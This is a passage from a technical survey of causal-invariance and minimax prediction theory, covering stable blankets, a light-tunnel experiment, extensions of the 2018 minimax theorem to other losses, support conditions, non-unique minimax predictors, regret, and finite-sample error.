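This minimax predictor does not come from an invariant set. How reliably Z alone predicts Y depends on how often M is 1, and the distribution of Y given both covariates depends on what M reveals about Y. If someone sets M equal to Y, predicting Y = M is always right. The minimax predictor would not be optimal in that environment, but its error would still be at most 0.09. So although invariance is sufficient for some worst-case guarantees, a predictor can have a low worst-case risk without it.

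Step 1 of the proof fails here because no distribution in the family makes Z uninformative. Z agrees with Y at least 90 percent of the time under every intervention on M.

If someone can also intervene on Z, the counterexample no longer holds. Independent coin flips can then replace both Z and M, leaving the covariates with no information about Y, so no predictor can have an error below 0.25, and the constant 1/2 is minimax. The other predictor does worse. With M = 0, its error is 0.5 if Z is a coin flip and 1 if someone sets Z to the opposite of Y. For the same reason, the result for arbitrary interventions on all covariates needs no graphical condition, because every direct effect of Y is manipulable and A2 therefore excludes no graph.

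The two examples with M and Z have the same arrows, but using Z lowers the worst-case risk from 0.25 to 0.09 in one and raises it from 0.67 to 0.75 in the other. For a causal graph of this shape, the graph alone therefore doesn't determine whether to use the protected effect. Kühne and colleagues proved that every graph that violates the condition has a regression model in which the stable blanket is not minimax, even with the strong interventions in A2 available. Every graph also has a model in which the stable blanket is minimax, such as one where the parents determine Y exactly.

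### Simulations

Kühne and colleagues included the stable blanket in the simulated games described in the first section. The outcome in these games has two parents and two effects, one protected and one manipulable. The manipulable effect has an effect of its own. The opponent shifts one parent and the manipulable effect by bounded amounts, either to maximize the error or to minimize the average prediction.

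In the linear version, the equations imply an error of 0.16 for the parent predictor and about 0.083 for the stable blanket, whatever the shifts. Using the protected effect therefore removes nearly half of the parent predictor's error. The predictor that uses all five covariates has an error of only about 0.016 when nobody intervenes, but a constant shift of 1 in the manipulable effect raises it to about 0.35, and shifts that vary from case to case can raise it further.

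In a nonlinear version, neural networks learned the predictors from 50,000 observations. The ranking was the same, but the errors of the parent and stable-blanket predictors rose slightly as the permitted shifts grew. For the parent predictor, the increase came entirely from estimation error, because the opponent moved the covariates to regions where the fitted function was inaccurate. For the stable blanket, about 80 percent of the increase arose because the shifts made some outcome values more common, and the protected effect is less informative about those values. More training data made both of these predictors more stable but did not stabilize the predictor that used every covariate.

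### The light-tunnel experiment

The physical experiment used a computer-controlled light tunnel that Gamella and colleagues developed to test causal methods. A lamp with red, green and blue settings illuminates infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The outcome was whether the infrared reading at position 1 exceeded a threshold. The covariates were the three lamp settings and the four sensor readings at positions 2 and 3.

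Interventions affected only the readings at position 3, through an extra infrared light and a polarizing filter whose settings could depend on the outcome. In the training data, the infrared reading at position 3 tended to be higher when the outcome was 1. Some interventions could reverse this association.

Kühne and colleagues trained the predictors on 10,000 observations from each of three environments. They also simulated an opponent who wanted the lowest possible average prediction. The opponent had 49 candidate environments, each with 1,000 observations. It used 500 observations from each to choose an environment, and the researchers used the other 500 to measure the error. In the reported runs, the opponent could choose only among the 1 to 24 environments closest to a reference environment.

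The published causal information about the tunnel suggested a graph in which the lamp settings are the only common causes of the readings at positions 1 and 2. The stable blanket would then be the lamp settings alone. This graph also implies that, given the lamp settings, the infrared readings at different positions are independent, as are the visible-light readings. Tests on the training data rejected these independences in most environments, and rejected them strongly when the researchers pooled the data. Gamella and colleagues had warned that a missing arrow in their graph does not rule out an effect or a hidden confounder. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause such as background light.

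They found the stable blanket under the revised graph using a construction from Xiang (2026), *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*. The blanket now includes the readings at position 2, because they carry information about the background light, which also affects the outcome.

When there are hidden variables, the graph alone may not determine which invariant set predicts best. In another of their examples, two invariant sets have errors of 1/(1 + a²) and 3/4, where a is the strength of one causal effect. The first set has the lower error when a = 2 (0.2 versus 0.75) but the higher error when a = 1/2 (0.8 versus 0.75). This problem does not arise in the light tunnel because one candidate set contains all the others.

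The opponent could lower the average prediction substantially only when the predictor used all the covariates. That predictor also had the largest error when the opponent had many environments to choose from. The predictor based on the lamp settings resisted manipulation but had a larger error than the one that also used the readings at position 2, even in the reference environment.

The researchers also adapted the method of Pfister and colleagues to yes-or-no outcomes. The method needs no causal graph. It averages predictors over the subsets of covariates that pass an invariance test and predict well. From the three training environments, it selected exactly the lamp settings and the readings at position 2. This predictor had the lowest error whenever the opponent could choose among at least five environments.

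The experiment did not measure worst-case risk, since the opponent sought low predictions rather than large errors. It does show the practical disadvantage of relying on the parents alone, here the lamp settings. It also shows that some mistakes about the graph do more harm than others. Overlooking the background light somewhat reduced accuracy, but the predictor remained stable. Treating the readings at position 3 as protected would have led to the predictor that used every covariate, which the opponent could exploit.

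## From squared error to other losses: 2019 to 2026

The outcome in the light tunnel was a yes-or-no event, and Kühne and colleagues scored the predictions by squared error. Other users might count wrong guesses, penalize confident mistakes more heavily, or score only whether a predictor ranks cases correctly. The 2018 proof uses squared error in only one step, so the minimax result still holds under most of these changes.

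### What the proof needs from a criterion

Step 1 builds the decoupled distribution without mentioning a loss. The other two steps each make one demand:

- For step 2, f_S must have the best possible score under every distribution in the family that makes N independent of S and Y.
- For step 3, the score of f_S must depend only on the joint distribution of S and Y.

Suppose the criterion is the average of a loss ℓ(y, a), where y is the outcome and a is the action. The action may be a number, a class or a probability distribution. Let f_S(x_S) be an action with the smallest expected loss given X_S = x_S. Because S is invariant, the same action is best throughout the family.

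Such a loss meets both requirements. Step 2 works as it did in 2018, with the best action replacing the conditional mean. Step 3 holds because ℓ(Y, f_S(X)) depends only on Y and the variables in S.

In the running example, the table compares the best action given X1 with the best rule that uses both covariates in training. Lower is better in every row. Pinball loss at 0.9 is 0.9 per unit of error when the outcome is above the prediction and 0.1 per unit when it is below. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave the actual outcome.

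| Criterion | Best action given X1 = x1 | Its expected loss | Both covariates, training | Both covariates, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean, x1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Absolute error | median, x1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Pinball loss at 0.9 | 90 percent quantile, x1 + 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Log score for Y | normal distribution, mean x1, variance 1 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 2.57 |
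| Brier score for the event Y > 0 | probability of the event | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0–1 loss for the event Y > 0 | "yes" if x1 > 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The Brier score is the squared error of a stated probability, and 0–1 loss counts wrong guesses. Under both losses, using the second covariate improves predictions in training but worsens them once it carries no information about Y. Someone who knows the distribution of Y given S can therefore choose a loss later and work out the right action from that distribution.

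For a given loss, the proof requires only that the best action given S never changes, which is a slightly weaker condition than invariance of that whole distribution. For example, if interventions could change the spread of e but not its mean, x1 would still be the best prediction given X1 under squared error, but the forecast in the fourth row would no longer be correct.

### Two published extensions

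In *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, Visentin and Cheridito (2025) proved a version of the theorem for general objectives. Their Theorem 3.5 allows several outcomes and any objective computed from the outcomes and the action. It requires that no covariate be both an effect of one outcome and a cause of another. If a rule based on the outcomes' parents minimizes the average objective in training, then no rule based on all the covariates has a smaller worst case over interventions that preserve the outcomes' mechanism and keep the parents within the range of values they had in training.

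The proof uses the same decoupled distribution as in 2018 but replaces the argument about conditional means with an interchangeability principle from optimization theory. Under mild conditions, this principle guarantees that a rule that minimizes the average objective also gives the best action at almost every individual value of the parents. Step 2 requires this because an intervention can make any of those values more common.

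Kühne and colleagues took a narrower class of losses but allowed any invariant set. Their losses are "strictly consistent for the mean", meaning that for any distribution of Y, only predicting the mean of Y minimizes the expected loss. Squared error has this property, as do the Brier and log scores for yes-or-no outcomes, where the mean is the probability of a yes. Absolute error does not, because its best prediction is the median.

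Their Lemma 18 supplies step 2. If W is the information available and Z is any prediction computed from it, then

E[ℓ(Y, Z)] ≥ E[ℓ(Y, E[Y | W])]

When both sides are finite, they are equal only if Z is the conditional mean with probability 1. Proposition 15 then states that if f_S has finite worst-case risk, it is minimax over all distributions that preserve the distribution of Y given S. The proposition compares all measurable predictors, while the 2018 theorem compared only continuous ones. The proposition also requires a density only for the covariates, so Y can be a yes-or-no outcome.

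The lemma also extends the stable blanket results to these losses. An insurer that scores its claim probabilities by the log score instead of squared error should therefore use the same covariates.

### Rankings, thresholds and weights

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It compares pairs of cases, so it is not an average of a loss on single cases. A higher AUC is better, so the aim is to maximize the smallest AUC in the family.

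AUC meets both requirements. The AUC of f_S depends only on S and Y. Under a decoupled distribution, f_S(x_S) is the probability of a positive outcome given all the covariates. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking cases by this probability gives the highest true-positive rate at every false-positive rate, and therefore the highest AUC.

But the guarantee may be no better than what a predictor gets by giving every case the same score. In the insurer's example, the chance of a claim is 0.3 without extra safety features and 0.1 with them. If half the cars have the features, the parent predictor's AUC is about 0.66. If every car has them, all cars receive the same score and the AUC is 0.5. The result is informative only when the parents keep varying, for example when drivers can repaint their cars but change nothing else.

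The F1 score, a common measure for rare outcomes, fails the first requirement. It equals 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Suppose the insurer flags a car when the predicted probability of a claim exceeds 0.2, so it flags the cars without safety features.

| Share of cars without the features | F1 of flagging only those cars | F1 of flagging every car |
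|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 5 percent | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The threshold of 0.2 is right only for the first row, although the chance of a claim given the features is the same in all three rows. Here the theorem's conclusion fails as well as its proof, because flagging every car has a worst-case F1 of 0.18 instead of 0.

Even so, the covariates in N are still unnecessary. Any rule that uses both S and N can be turned into one that uses only S by replacing the real values of N with random draws from a fixed distribution. Under any Q in the family, the new rule has the same F1 that the old rule would have under a decoupled distribution, so its worst-case F1 is no lower than the old rule's. The same argument works for every criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome and the prediction. With F1, the difficulty is choosing among the rules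 based on S.

Visentin and Cheridito's second experiment has a similar difficulty. The task is to choose holdings of 100 stocks, given 20 market factors, so as to minimize

−(mean return) + (γ/2)·(variance of return)

where γ measures aversion to risk. Variance depends on the mean return over all cases, so the objective is not an average loss and Theorem 3.5 does not cover it.

An example with one stock shows the problem. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the stock's return has mean 1 and variance 1 when a signal is on, and mean 0 when it is off. The investor should hold none of the stock when the signal is off. When it is on, the best holding is 1/(2 − p), where p is the share of time that the signal is on. An investor who trained with p = 0.9 would hold 0.91. If p may fall to 0.5, the objective could be as high as −0.145 with that holding, while a holding of 2/3 would keep it at or below −0.167.

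The parents still determine the proportions between holdings in different states, and p only rescales them all. Rescaling does not change the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by its standard deviation, which Visentin and Cheridito used to measure performance. The parent-based portfolio's ratio held up under a wide range of random interventions, while the other portfolios' ratios fell quickly. Their plots therefore agree with the theory even though the objective fails step 2.

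Weighting errors by a covariate in N creates a problem at step 3 instead. Suppose the insurer multiplies each squared error by a weight that depends on the car's color. The weight is constant for any given color, so f_S is still best under a decoupled distribution. But the risk of f_S now depends on whether large errors occur on heavily weighted cars, and decoupling changes that.

The conclusion still holds if interventions can fix N at the value whose weight, w, is largest. The weighted risk of f_S never exceeds w·E[(Y − f_S(X))²]. When N is fixed at that value, every other predictor has at least this much risk for the same joint distribution of S and Y.

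The minimax result can fail if the interventions are more limited. Let Y = X1 + e, where e is 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 otherwise, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. Let Z be a covariate that equals 1 in one-fifth of cases under every intervention, and weight those cases by 5 and all others by 0. Predicting x1 has a weighted risk of 1 if Z is independent of e, but 4 if Z equals 1 exactly when e is 2. Predicting x1 + 0.75 has a weighted risk of about 1.56 however Z depends on e, because the error is always 1.25 in one direction or the other.

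### Constant risk and worst-case risk

If a predictor's risk is the same under every intervention, its risk at test time will match its risk in training. Earlier sections used this fact for models with additive noise, and *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied how far it extends to other losses.

They started with single-number predictions in the model Y = f(X) + noise, allowing a hidden confounder. Suppose the loss depends only on the difference between outcome and prediction, and the best prediction of the noise alone is zero. Then f has constant risk and is the unique minimax predictor. Under absolute error, for instance, the noise must have median zero. To predict the 90 percent quantile, one adds the noise's 90 percent quantile to f.

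As Henzi and colleagues note, squared error is the only loss for the mean that depends on the difference alone. Other losses for the mean need not give constant risk, even with additive noise. One example is

ℓ(y, q) = e^y − e^q − e^q·(y − q)

where e^y is the exponential function. In the running example, its expected value for the parent predictor is about 0.65 when someone sets X1 to 0, and about 1.76 when someone sets X1 to 1. If X1 cannot exceed 1, the predictor x1 is still minimax, with a worst-case risk of 1.76.

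Their main subject is probabilistic prediction, in which the forecast is a whole distribution for Y. A scoring rule is proper if forecasting the true distribution minimizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The natural candidate is the interventional forecast, which gives, for each x, the distribution Y would have if someone set the covariates to x. Without hidden confounders, this is the distribution of Y given its parents.

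Their Proposition 2 shows that the interventional forecast is minimax if its risk is constant over all interventions. Theorem 3 shows that constant risk is often unattainable. In its setting, the noise is normal, one covariate sets the mean of Y, which can be any real number, and another sets the spread, which can be any positive number. If every hard intervention is possible, the interventional forecast does not have constant risk under any strictly proper scoring rule.

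According to the paper's abstract, this shows that arbitrary shifts do not, in general, permit forecasts that are invariant and robust (minimax). But the theorem rules out only constant risk. Let Y = X1 + X3·e, where X3 is now 1 or 2, and consider three forecasts, all normal with mean x1.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Log score when X3 = 1 | Log score when X3 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 (the interventional forecast) | 1.42 | 2.11 |
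| 1 in both cases | 1.42 | 2.92 |
| 3.13 if x3 = 1, and 2 if x3 = 2 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

The first forecast is minimax even though its risk is not constant, because no forecast can average below 2.11 when X3 = 2. The third has the same worst case, and its risk is constant only because it does badly in the easy case. Constant risk is convenient for proving that a forecast is minimax, but it does not itself lower errors.

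Hidden confounding makes the separation harder, because an intervention can then make the spread of Y depend on its noise. Henzi and colleagues calculated how six scoring rules respond to the spread σ. The log score rises by log σ, and the CRPS, another common score for forecast distributions, is multiplied by σ. So if the spread has a largest possible value, the interventional forecast's risk under either score is greatest when an intervention fixes the covariates at values that produce that spread. Every other forecast does at least as badly under that intervention, so the interventional forecast is minimax despite the confounder. This argument does not work for the quadratic score, whose values can have either sign.

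They recovered constant risk by restricting the interventions. The log score of the interventional forecast is constant as long as the average of log σ stays the same, regardless of the hidden confounder. If log σ is a weighted sum of the covariates, the interventions must not change the mean of that sum. For the CRPS, one would generally need to know how the covariates and the noise are related.

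Their example has two covariates correlated with the noise and an intervention of strength t that mixes the covariates. The interventional forecast has the same log score for every t. The forecast fitted to the training data is better at t = 0 but gets worse as t grows, much as least squares did in the earlier example with a hidden confounder.

### When the choice of score changes the forecast

If the family of distributions for an invariant set S contains the decoupled distributions, the distribution of Y given S is a minimax forecast under every proper score. Van Ommen (2019), in *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting*, found that without those distributions, the minimax forecast can depend on the score.

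The setting is a simplified version of the lung cancer example. Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, each with probability 1/2. M is a treatment, also 0 or 1, and hospitals may prescribe it by any policy, even one that depends on Y. Z is a symptom whose mechanism is the same in every hospital: it is always 1 if M differs from Y, and 0 or 1 with equal probability if M equals Y.

The only invariant set is the empty one, so the invariant forecast is always 1/2. But Z carries information about Y under every policy. If Z = 0, M must equal Y, so the diagnosis is certain. If Z = 1, let q be the forecast probability that M and Y differ.

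Under squared error, the expected loss is (1 − q)² for patients whose M differs from Y. For patients whose M equals Y, it is q²/2, because half of them have Z = 0 and cause no error. The hospital's policy determines the mix of the two groups, so the worst-case risk is the larger of the two losses. It is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − q)² = q²/2

The log score gives a different equation:

−log q = −(1/2)·log(1 − q)

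| Score | Best q | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of always forecasting 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (squared error) | 0.586 | 0.172 | 0.250 |
| Log | 0.618 | 0.481 | 0.693 |

The worst-case policies also differ, with M equal to Y for 58.6 percent of patients under the Brier score and 55.3 percent under the log score. Van Ommen concludes that one must choose an appropriate loss before making a decision in such a setting. If a doctor treats patients whose predicted probability is above 0.6, the choice between two reasonable scores would decide whether some patients get treatment.

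The two minimax forecasts have constant risk here and outperform the invariant one. They can do so because no policy makes M and Z jointly uninformative about Y, so step 1 fails. Under most policies, neither forecast is the true conditional distribution. Each balances the losses that the policies can cause, and the right balance depends on the loss function.

A change in the outcome's own equation can have a similar effect, even for someone who cares about average performance. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) studies forecasters who expect a parameter such as the spread to shift after training. If the shift is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the asymmetry of a proper loss determines which way they should move from their honest forecast.

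Suppose that the standard deviation of e in the running example, which was 1 in training, will be either 2 or 1/2 with equal probability. The best normal forecast centered on x1 then has a standard deviation of about 1.46 under the log score, which penalizes overconfidence heavily, but about 0.86 under the quadratic score, which rewards a sharp forecast when the spread turns out to be small. X1 is no longer an invariant set here. The right prediction of the mean is still x1, but there is no single right distribution to forecast.

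### When the best guess is stable but its accuracy is not

With 0–1 loss, the best action given S is the most likely class, which can stay the same even when its probability changes a lot. This matters for methods that look for invariance in training data, such as Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization, which searches for a representation of the covariates on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. Kühne and colleagues constructed an example where this test is too weak under 0–1 loss.

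In environment E, the parent X1 equals 1 with probability E/10. Y equals 1 with probability 3/4 if X1 = 1 and 1/4 if X1 = 0. X2 is a copy of Y with an error rate of E/10. The predictor is trained on environments 1, 2 and 3 and may later be used in environment 8.

| Environment | Probability that Y = 1 given X2 = 1 | Accuracy of guessing Y = X2 | Accuracy of guessing Y = X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
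| 2 (training) | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 3 (training) | 0.61 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 8 (test) | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

In all three training environments, the best guess based on X2 is X2 itself, so X2 passes the test. Guessing Y = X2 is also more accurate on average there than guessing Y = X1, 0.8 against 0.75. In environment 8, however, the accuracy of guessing Y = X2 falls to 0.2. {X1} is the only invariant subset of the covariates, and guessing Y = X1 has accuracy 0.75 in every environment.

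The lowest accuracy in training was already a warning, at 0.7 for X2 and 0.75 for X1. The more serious weakness is that X2 can remain the best guess given X2 while being right barely more than half the time, so a stable best guess guarantees only the accuracy of a coin flip. Invariance of the outcome's whole distribution given X1 guarantees an accuracy of 3/4.

Kühne and colleagues suggest replacing 0–1 loss in the invariance test with a loss that is strictly consistent for the mean. The best prediction given X2 = 1 is then the probability in the second column, which changes from 0.79 to 0.61 across the training environments, so the test rejects X2. It still accepts X1. A user who cares about the number of wrong guesses can use this loss to choose covariates and then convert the predicted probabilities into guesses.

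The stricter loss does not help if the training environments all change the covariates in the same way. In another of their examples, Y is standard normal, X1 = Y + δ + v1 and X2 = δ + v2, where v1 and v2 are independent standard normal noise and the shift δ varies between environments. The difference X1 − X2 cancels δ, so the predictor (x1 − x2)/3 has a squared error of 2/3 in every training environment, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. This predictor passes the test of invariant risk minimization even under squared error. If someone later replaces X1 with independent standard normal noise while δ is 3, the predictor's error rises to about 2.2, while predicting zero still has an error of 1.

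## Support, infinite risk and ties: the exact conditions

Invariance tests can compare environments only at covariate values that occur in them, and training data can likewise identify f_S only at values that occur in training. Suppose X1 in the running example is uniform between 0 and 1 in training instead of normal. The data then show that the mean of Y is x1 in that range, but not what it is at x1 = 10. A function that equals x1 up to 1 and stays at 1 after that fits the training distribution as well as x1 does. If someone sets X1 to 10 and the equation is still Y = X1 + e, this function has an expected squared error of 1 + 9² = 82.

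Theorem 4 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018) defines f_S as the conditional mean of Y in training, yet its test family may include distributions in which X1 lies between 2 and 3. Requiring Y to have "the same conditional distribution as in training" has no clear meaning there, because the training data had no such cases. Visentin and Cheridito therefore restrict the parents to their training support, the smallest closed set that has probability 1 in training. They remark that Theorem 4 needs this condition too.

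Whether the theorem needs a support condition depends on what f_S means. A structural equation gives Y a distribution at every value of the parents, including values that never occurred. If f_S is the mean of that distribution, the three-step proof works at any parent values, and f_S is minimax without a support condition, but it can't be learned from the training data alone. If f_S is instead whatever function fits the training data best, the theorem needs some further condition. The linear Theorem 1 doesn't, because knowing a line on an interval determines it everywhere. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mention this as an advantage of assuming linearity.

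Only the covariates in S matter here. X2 can reach 1,000,000 even if it was never near that value in training, because the predictor x1 does not depend on X2.

### Why the support condition is not enough

Visentin and Cheridito's theorem concerns any rule based on the parents that minimizes the average objective in training. Let X1 again be uniform between 0 and 1, and consider the rule that predicts x1 everywhere except at x1 = 0.5, where it predicts 10. The value 0.5 has probability zero in training, so this rule has the same minimal training risk as predicting x1 everywhere. If an intervention sets X1 to 0.5, the support of X1 becomes that single point, which lies inside the training support, so the condition holds. But the rule's error is then 1 + 9.5² = 91.25, while predicting x1 everywhere gives an error of 1. The rule minimizes training risk but is not minimax, so the theorem is false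 as written.

The gap in the proof is in the step that uses the interchangeability principle. The principle guarantees that the action is best at almost every value of the parents under the training distribution, but the proof requires this under the test distribution. These can differ because an intervention can put all its probability on a value that had probability zero in training.

### Three remedies

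One remedy is to require absolute continuity, meaning that any set of parent values with probability zero in training must also have probability zero at test time. This repairs the proof directly and implies the support condition. It also excludes setting a continuous parent to a constant, but still allows drawing X1 uniformly between 0.499 and 0.501.

The 2018 density condition refers to a common measure μ rather than the training distribution. If μ is ordinary length, the condition allows X1 to move to the interval from 2 to 3 even if that interval has probability zero in training. The two conditions agree on S when the training density is positive everywhere, as it is for the normal X1 in the running example.

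The measure μ must also be a product of one measure for S and one for N, because otherwise the decoupled distribution may not be in the family. For example, if X2 can never be more than 1 away from X1, drawing them independently would produce impossible pairs. The result can still hold through assumption A1 of Kühne and colleagues if interventions can make X2 equal to X1 plus independent noise between −1 and 1.

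A second remedy is continuity. If the true f_S and the fitted function are both continuous, the exception at 0.5 is impossible, because two continuous functions that agree almost everywhere in training agree at every point of the training support. Kühne and colleagues rely on this in a footnote, where they also require all test values to lie within the combined support of the training environments. This remedy covers hard interventions inside the support, but not beyond it.

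Predicting outside the training support requires a third kind of assumption, that the function belongs to a restricted class. Christiansen and colleagues require that any two functions in the class that agree on the training support agree everywhere. Weighted sums of known functions such as x and x² satisfy this if their values on the training support determine the weights. So do differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside the training support.

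They also proved that continuity alone is too weak. For any continuous predictor, some continuous function equals x1 between 0 and 1 but differs from the predictor by 100 at x1 = 2. If that function is the true one, setting X1 to 2 gives the predictor an error of 10,001, although an error of 1 is achievable. The 100 could be any number, so no training data can guarantee a bound on the error outside the support, even for someone who knows exactly which covariates are the parents.

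Between these extremes, a limit on the slope gives a partial guarantee. If the true and fitted functions agree on the support and neither has a slope steeper than K, they can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from the support. When the parents are independent of the noise, this difference adds at most 4K²δ² to the worst-case risk. With K = 2, that is 0.16 at a distance of 0.1 but 16 at a distance of 1, so the guarantee is useful only close to the training data.

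Extrapolation can fail even when the outcome's equation is known to be linear. In the earlier example with a hidden confounder, let an outside variable A shift the covariate, so that X = g(A) + H + v. If A stayed between 0 and 1 in training, setting it to 2 shifts X by an unknown amount. Christiansen and colleagues showed that if g may be any continuous function, every predictor except the causal function can do arbitrarily worse than the best predictor in some model that fits the training data. The causal function's error is still 2 for any g.

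### Infinite worst-case risk

Let Y = X1·(1 + e), where interventions can set X1 to any number. The parent predictor is still x1, but the variance of Y given X1 = x1 is x1². If an intervention sets X1 to c, every predictor has an error of at least c². Since c can be arbitrarily large, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk, so every predictor is minimax. This includes the predictor that always predicts zero, even though its error at X1 = c is 2c², twice that of the parent predictor.

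Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that all variables have finite variance. This does not exclude the example, because Y has finite variance under every single intervention on X1, and only the supremum over all interventions is infinite. Kühne and colleagues therefore assume that f_S has finite worst-case risk. If that risk were infinite, the theorem's conclusion would still be true, but trivially so, because every predictor would have infinite worst-case risk.

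Rescaling the loss sometimes solves the problem. If each squared error is divided by x1² (for nonzero x1), the parent predictor x1 has an expected error of 1 at every value of X1, and the predictor that always outputs zero has an expected error of 2. The weight depends only on a parent, so the proof still works, and x1 is minimax under the new loss with a finite worst-case risk. Another solution is to set a realistic limit on X1. If X1 must stay between −3 and 3, the worst-case risk of x1 under the original loss is 9.

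### Other predictors with the same worst case

A finite worst-case risk does not make the minimax predictor unique. Let X1 be 0 or 1, and let

Y = X1 + (1 + X1)·e

X2 = Y + u

The variance of Y given X1 is then 1 at x1 = 0 and 4 at x1 = 1. The parent predictor's worst case is X1 = 1, where its error is 4. A predictor that matches it at x1 = 1 but differs from it by a at x1 = 0 has an error of 1 + a² at x1 = 0. This is at most 4 when |a| ≤ √3 (about 1.73), so every such predictor is also minimax.

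Some minimax predictors use X2. For example, one predicts 1 when x1 = 1 and x2/2, limited to the range from −1 to 1, when x1 = 0. In the x1 = 0 case, the most damaging intervention makes the prediction −1 when Y is positive and 1 when Y is negative, which gives an error of about 3.60.

| Predictor | X1 = 0, X2 as in training | X1 = 0, most damaging X2 | X1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
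| √3 at x1 = 0, and 1 at x1 = 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| limited x2/2 at x1 = 0, and 1 at x1 = 1 | 0.53 | 3.60 | 4 |

The last predictor uses an effect of the outcome and has the same worst-case risk as the parent predictor, although its training error when X1 = 0 is almost half the parent predictor's. So the theorem shows that using non-causal covariates cannot lower the worst-case risk, but not that using them must raise it.

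Let V be the parent predictor's worst-case risk. By the earlier formula for the risk under do(x), a rival f can be minimax only if

|f(x) − f_S(x_S)| ≤ √(V − Var(Y | x_S))

at every x. For predictors that use only the parents, this condition is also sufficient. Predictors that use other covariates have less room, because an intervention can make those covariates depend on Y, as in the third column of the table.

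If the variance of Y is the same at all values of the parents, as in the original running example, where it is always 1, the right side is zero everywhere and f_S is the only minimax predictor. If the family contains only distributions with densities, predictors that differ from f_S only on a set of zero volume also tie with it, but this makes no practical difference.

Restricting the competing predictors to linear functions does not by itself remove the ties. In the example with unequal variances, a + (1 − a)·x1 is minimax for every a between −√3 and √3. Arbitrarily large interventions remove these ties if the noise variance stays bounded, as in Christiansen and colleagues' uniqueness result for linear predictors.

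### Worst-case regret

Ties and infinite risks both arise because the worst-case criterion counts errors that no predictor could avoid. Regret subtracts them. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, define the regret of f under a distribution P as

E_P[(Y − f(X))²] − inf over g of E_P[(Y − g(X))²]

where g ranges over a chosen class of predictors. They note that when noise levels differ between environments, the noisiest one can dominate the worst-case squared error. Suppose that Y has mean 0 and variance 1 in one environment, mean 1 and variance 9 in another, and that there are no useful covariates. Predicting q gives errors of 1 + q² and 9 + (1 − q)². The larger of the two is smallest at q = 1, which ignores the first environment entirely. The regrets are q² and (1 − q)², so the best choice for regret is q = 1/2.

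If the family contains only hard interventions, using regret instead of risk solves both problems. The parent predictor has zero regret under every intervention, because when the covariates are constant, the best prediction is the mean of Y. The predictor that is off by √3 at x1 = 0 has a regret of 3 there. In the example Y = X1·(1 + e), when X1 is set to c, always predicting zero has a regret of c², while predicting x1 has zero regret.

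The problems return with the larger 2018 family because it includes interventions that make the other covariates excellent predictors of Y. In the running example, x1 already has a regret of 0.5 in training. If an intervention makes X2 a copy of Y with negligible or no noise, the best predictor's error is almost zero and the regret of x1 is almost 1.

No other continuous predictor has a lower worst-case regret. With X1 fixed, such a predictor's output hardly changes over a sufficiently narrow interval of x2 values. An intervention can encode Y in the position of X2 within that interval, for instance by setting X2 to an increasing function of Y that maps the whole number line into the interval. The best predictor can then recover Y from X2, but the other predictor's output is nearly constant, so its regret is at least about 1.

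The same argument applies whenever N contains a continuous covariate that interventions can control freely. Worst-case regret then equals worst-case risk for f_S, so it can again be infinite and ties can again occur.

A narrower comparison avoids this. Let the class of g contain only functions of the parents, so that regret measures the excess over f_S:

E_P[(Y − f(X))²] − E_P[(Y − f_S(X))²]

This excess is always zero for f_S. For any other predictor f, the excess under the intervention that sets the covariates to x is (f(x) − f_S(x_S))², which is positive wherever the two predictors differ. So if all hard interventions are possible, f_S is the only predictor whose worst-case excess is zero, whatever the noise levels. The predictor in the table that uses X2, for example, has a worst-case excess of about 2.60. The risk of f_S must be finite under each distribution, but the supremum of the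 risk can be infinite. Worst-case excess seems the better way to express what is special about the parents, though it doesn't measure how large the errors are.

Freni and colleagues use regret without assuming a causal model or an invariant set. They minimize the largest regret over the training environments and prove that this also minimizes the largest regret over all mixtures of those environments. For a fixed predictor, risk is linear in the mixing proportions and the best achievable risk is concave, so regret is convex and reaches its maximum at one of the training environments. If the covariate distribution never changes, the guarantee extends to new environments whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones, although for squared error this also requires a further assumption, such as constant noise variance. Neither guarantee covers covariate values outside the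 training support, so extrapolation still requires additional assumptions.

### Predictors fitted to finite samples

So far f_S has been the exact conditional mean. A fitted predictor f̂_S that uses only S differs from it by some error Δ(x_S). Kühne and colleagues split its risk under an environment e into two parts:

R_e(f̂_S) = R_e(f_S) + E_e[Δ(X_S)²]

The cross term vanishes because Y has mean f_S(X_S) given X_S in every environment. Ordinary training makes the second part small on average under the training distribution, but an opponent can move the parents to wherever Δ is largest, as in the simulated games. A worst-case guarantee therefore requires a small error at every value the parents can reach.

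In the running example, suppose the analyst knows the equation is linear without a constant term and estimates the slope from 10,000 cases, with a standard error of about 0.01. A slope of 1.01 adds 0.0001 to the error in training, but it adds 1 when someone sets X1 to 100 and 100 when someone sets it to 1,000. If X1 has no limit, the worst-case risk is infinite for every slope except exactly 1. So the fitted parent predictor has infinite worst-case risk at any sample size, just like (x1 + x2)/2. If X1 stays between −3 and 3, a slope of 1.01 adds at most 0.0009.

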